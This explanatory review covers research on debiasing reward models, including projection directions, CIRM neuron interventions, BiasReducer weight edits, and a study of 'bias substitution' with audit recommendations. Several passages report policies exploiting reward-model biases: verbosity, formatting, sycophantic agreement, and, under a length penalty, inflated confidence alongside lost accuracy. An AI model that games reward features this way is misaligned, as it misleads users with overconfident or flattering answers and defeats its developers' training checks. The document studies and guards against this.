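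A direction that fixes one kind of length preference can worsen another. On RewardBench 2, the direction learned from maths solutions cut DeBERTa's rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.37 to 0.44. The AllenAI model had penalised padded maths solutions while favouring longer responses elsewhere, and the correction shifted its scores in favour of longer responses in both settings.

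For best-of-64 selection on open-ended prompts, the researchers built new directions from the longest and shortest responses to 293 other prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and score within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After an adjustment for length, responses selected with the corrected scores beat those selected with the original scores more than half the time for four of the five reward models, and 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model. On the maths problems, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain, as accuracy with the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

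### Why model-style sensitivity is harder to project out

Fein and colleagues argue that projection can't remove model-style sensitivity, because resemblance to one language model's writing is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt. A single direction works for length because a long response is recognisably long whatever its topic. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be recognisable by its headings in one response and its choice of examples in another, and those examples may also be good.

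Their evidence for this is indirect. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removed the direction it had used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The first classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 for length but only 0.66 to 0.85 for model style, so one direction captures model style less completely. But the second classifier scored only 0.53 to 0.62 for model style, so another linear correction would have little to remove. This suggests that any remaining signal isn't linear.

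They did not report removing a model-style direction and measuring the sensitivity again, so their work does not show how much a projection would help. They did run that test for sycophancy, and the correction reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On knowledge questions, the AllenAI model's rate of agreement with users' wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. On questions that the model had first got wrong, its agreement with users' correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%.

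### Changing individual neurons at scoring time

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, a method that changes activations throughout the network instead of just before the final layer. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, CIRM correlates the activation of each neuron (a single unit in the network) with five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks and word overlap with the prompt. For each feature, it selects the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values from the 500 examples, so these neurons pass the same values to the rest of the network for every response.

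The developers also tested how the corrected scores affect a policy. They had a reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They then trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The table gives results for FsfairX as the reward model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo's responses, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

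| Correction to FsfairX | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length of policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Fitted length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 47.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

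The CIRM paper emphasises that its method avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard comparisons. With FsfairX, it did so mainly by changing very little, since the tuning procedure selected only about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy widened slightly. With GRM, a smaller reward model, the procedure selected about 21,000 neurons, and Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% while Easy accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

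CIRM raised both win rates for the policy in the table, while the two length corrections raised one and lowered the other. But the policy's answers stayed almost as long as before. The judge is a weak check on formatting, because GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Choosing the correction for each dataset

The methods above apply the same correction to every dataset, whereas *BiasReducer* prepares a set of corrections and chooses among them. It first trains a small network to detect named attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, in the difference between two responses' activations. The network learns what to detect from natural differences between responses, and it learns which direction means more of an attribute from controlled rewrites, such as a lengthened and a shortened version.

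In the second step, the method finds the direction C in which activations vary with the attribute and edits the weights w of the reward model's final layer:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ equal to 1, differences along C no longer affect the scores. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

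The third step needs only responses and scores from the new dataset, not preference labels. The method ranks each attribute twice, by how strongly it varies with the scores and by how much its edit would change the scores, and then adds the two ranks. One version applies only the edit with the best total, and the other combines several of the top edits.

The combined version raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, the set of real votes in which people preferred the shorter response to a longer one with at least as much formatting. Average accuracy there rose 18.0 points, from 32.8% to about 51%, and RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

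A reward model that picked at random would get 50% on this set, so the correction removed most of a strong bias towards long, formatted responses. The result doesn't show that the corrected models score a short response higher only when it is better, because the shorter response is the right choice in every pair. RM-Bench's Hard comparisons are one-sided in the same way, and the fitted length correction raised accuracy far more on them while sharply lowering it on the Easy comparisons.

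The selection step has a related weakness. If long answers in a new dataset are better because they are complete, scores will vary with length there too, and the method may choose the length edit. Without preference labels, the method can't distinguish a justified influence on scores from a bias.

*BiasReducer* goes further than most work in checking how corrected scores affect a model's responses. It uses the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B for best-of-n selection and GRPO training, with two small language models as policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that the edited scores led to less needless verbosity and sycophancy at comparable quality.

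### A length penalty with side effects

*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with Fein and colleagues' work, tests what happens to other features when a correction succeeds on its target. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and a penalty for length:

corrected score = r(x,y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

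Training ran for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer that is 25 tokens shorter gains two points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with answers in the policy's own words | 56% | 41% |
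| Accuracy on MMLU, with multiple-choice answers | unchanged | unchanged |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy more confident, even though its confidence became less informative and it got many more open-ended questions wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change. The policy did not give in to users' suggestions significantly more or less often.

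The researchers call this bias substitution. A correction removes the reward for one feature, and training then exploits another feature correlated with it. They give a plausible explanation of how a length penalty could make responses sound more confident. Hedges take up words, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to penalise hedging.

The experiment shows that the penalty caused the harm, but not that it did so in this way. Shorter answers may leave less room for caveats and for working out the answer. Asking the original model for answers of about 170 tokens would help test this. If its confidence rose and its accuracy fell by similar amounts, brevity would be the explanation. The confidence increase of 0.04 is also small next to the 15-point loss of accuracy. The result comes from one policy, one reward model and a fixed penalty not fitted to the size of the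 bias.

Features often vary together, so the same problem can arise elsewhere. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other Reddit users judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery, although it did not clearly do so in the GRPO experiment.

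### What published corrections have reported

The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own re-evaluation. Another twelve found that the quality of a policy's writing improved, but did not report changes in a stated list of other style features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in policy quality.

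This finding shows that evidence is missing, not that all 30 corrections failed. The twelve improvements may be real, but a method can improve average quality while making a policy more flattering. A developer who corrects several biases in turn would then carry that flattery into the next round.

### Why a fixed set of responses can't settle it

Even careful tests on a fixed set of responses cannot establish whether a correction will succeed in training, according to a proof in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The proof keeps the test responses, the reward model and the correction the same and changes only the policy that training starts from. Every score an auditor could calculate from the test responses then stays the same, including one that uses the responses' true quality, but the correction can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another.

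In a simplified version of the paper's construction, a reward model adds one point for each unit of length, confidence and correctness, though only correctness should count. An auditor measures the effect of length on the test responses, finds it is one point per unit, and subtracts it. Every test on those responses then shows that length has no effect of its own.

Training starts from a policy whose answers also vary in the three features. If the features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, removing the point for length changes the best policy's average for each other feature by the negative of that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy's answers. The table gives four starting policies.

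| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Better answers, but more confidence |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's longer answers are more cautious and more often correct. When training stops rewarding length, the policy writes fewer long answers, so its answers become less cautious and less often correct. The test responses came from other models, so they contain no information about these correlations. A larger or more varied test set from other models would have the same limitation.

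Tests that only check which response scores higher can miss a difference between two corrections, even when the starting policy is the same, because they ignore the scale of the scores.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof shows that fixed tests can mislead, but not how often. Real language models may have similar correlations between features, in which case a test on one would be informative about another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites cases where tests did mislead, including a comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

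The argument also depends on the test responses coming from a different source than the starting policy. If the starting policy wrote them, an auditor could observe its correlations and estimate the effect of training by weighting each response by exp(r/β), as the formula for the best policy implies. This works when β is large. In the GRPO experiment, β is 0.02, so a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's weight by about 5 × 10²¹. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the top-scoring response to each prompt, and the responses that matter most would be ones the starting policy hardly ever writes.

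Both calculations assume that training reaches the best policy for its objective. Most runs stop before that point, which makes the changes smaller but also harder to predict. The assumption is therefore no reason to trust fixed tests more.

Alongside the proof, the paper shows that measurements on the policies trained with the original and the corrected scores are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in true quality and in the listed features. In practice, nobody can measure true quality exactly, and because of sampling error, no feature will show a change of exactly zero. The auditor therefore has to substitute correctness or human ratings for true quality and decide beforehand how large a change in each feature is acceptable.

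The guarantee covers only the features on the list, and only their averages. A policy could become more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones without changing its average confidence. Comparing confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers would reveal this.

### Checking what the policy writes

The researchers recommend using the corrected scorer for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measuring several features of the resulting answers. For a training run, the auditor needs three versions of the policy: the starting model, one trained on the original scores, and one trained on the corrected scores. Comparing the starting model with the trained models shows the general effect of training, and comparing the two trained models shows the effect of the correction. The two runs should otherwise be the same, including the prompts and the amount of training,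 and each should be repeated with several random seeds.

Best-of-n selection needs no training and takes less compute, but it uses only the order of the scores, so it can't detect a change in their scale. It also can't produce answers the policy would rarely write. A developer who plans to train on the scores should therefore also do at least one short training run. The researchers also advise reporting the scale of the scores before and after the correction, removing prompt offsets before estimating a style's effect, and testing at least two starting policies from different model families.

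The auditor should measure the style that the correction targets and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. To measure correctness, the auditor needs questions that the policy answers in its own words, since the multiple-choice test did not detect the damage in the GRPO experiment. With 1,000 such questions for each policy, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy can be as large as four points, which is small enough to detect a loss of 15 points but not a loss of two points.

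If quality falls, the auditor can repeat the test at a quarter, half and three quarters of the full correction. If quality improves at half strength but falls at full strength, the full correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the style probably carried information about quality that the reward model had no other way to detect, and a weaker correction won't solve the problem.

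People should also read a random sample of answers from the two trained policies side by side, without knowing which is which. They can notice a new pattern that nobody thought to list, such as frequent mentions of goblins. The auditor can then count it in all the answers and add it to the list for the next correction.
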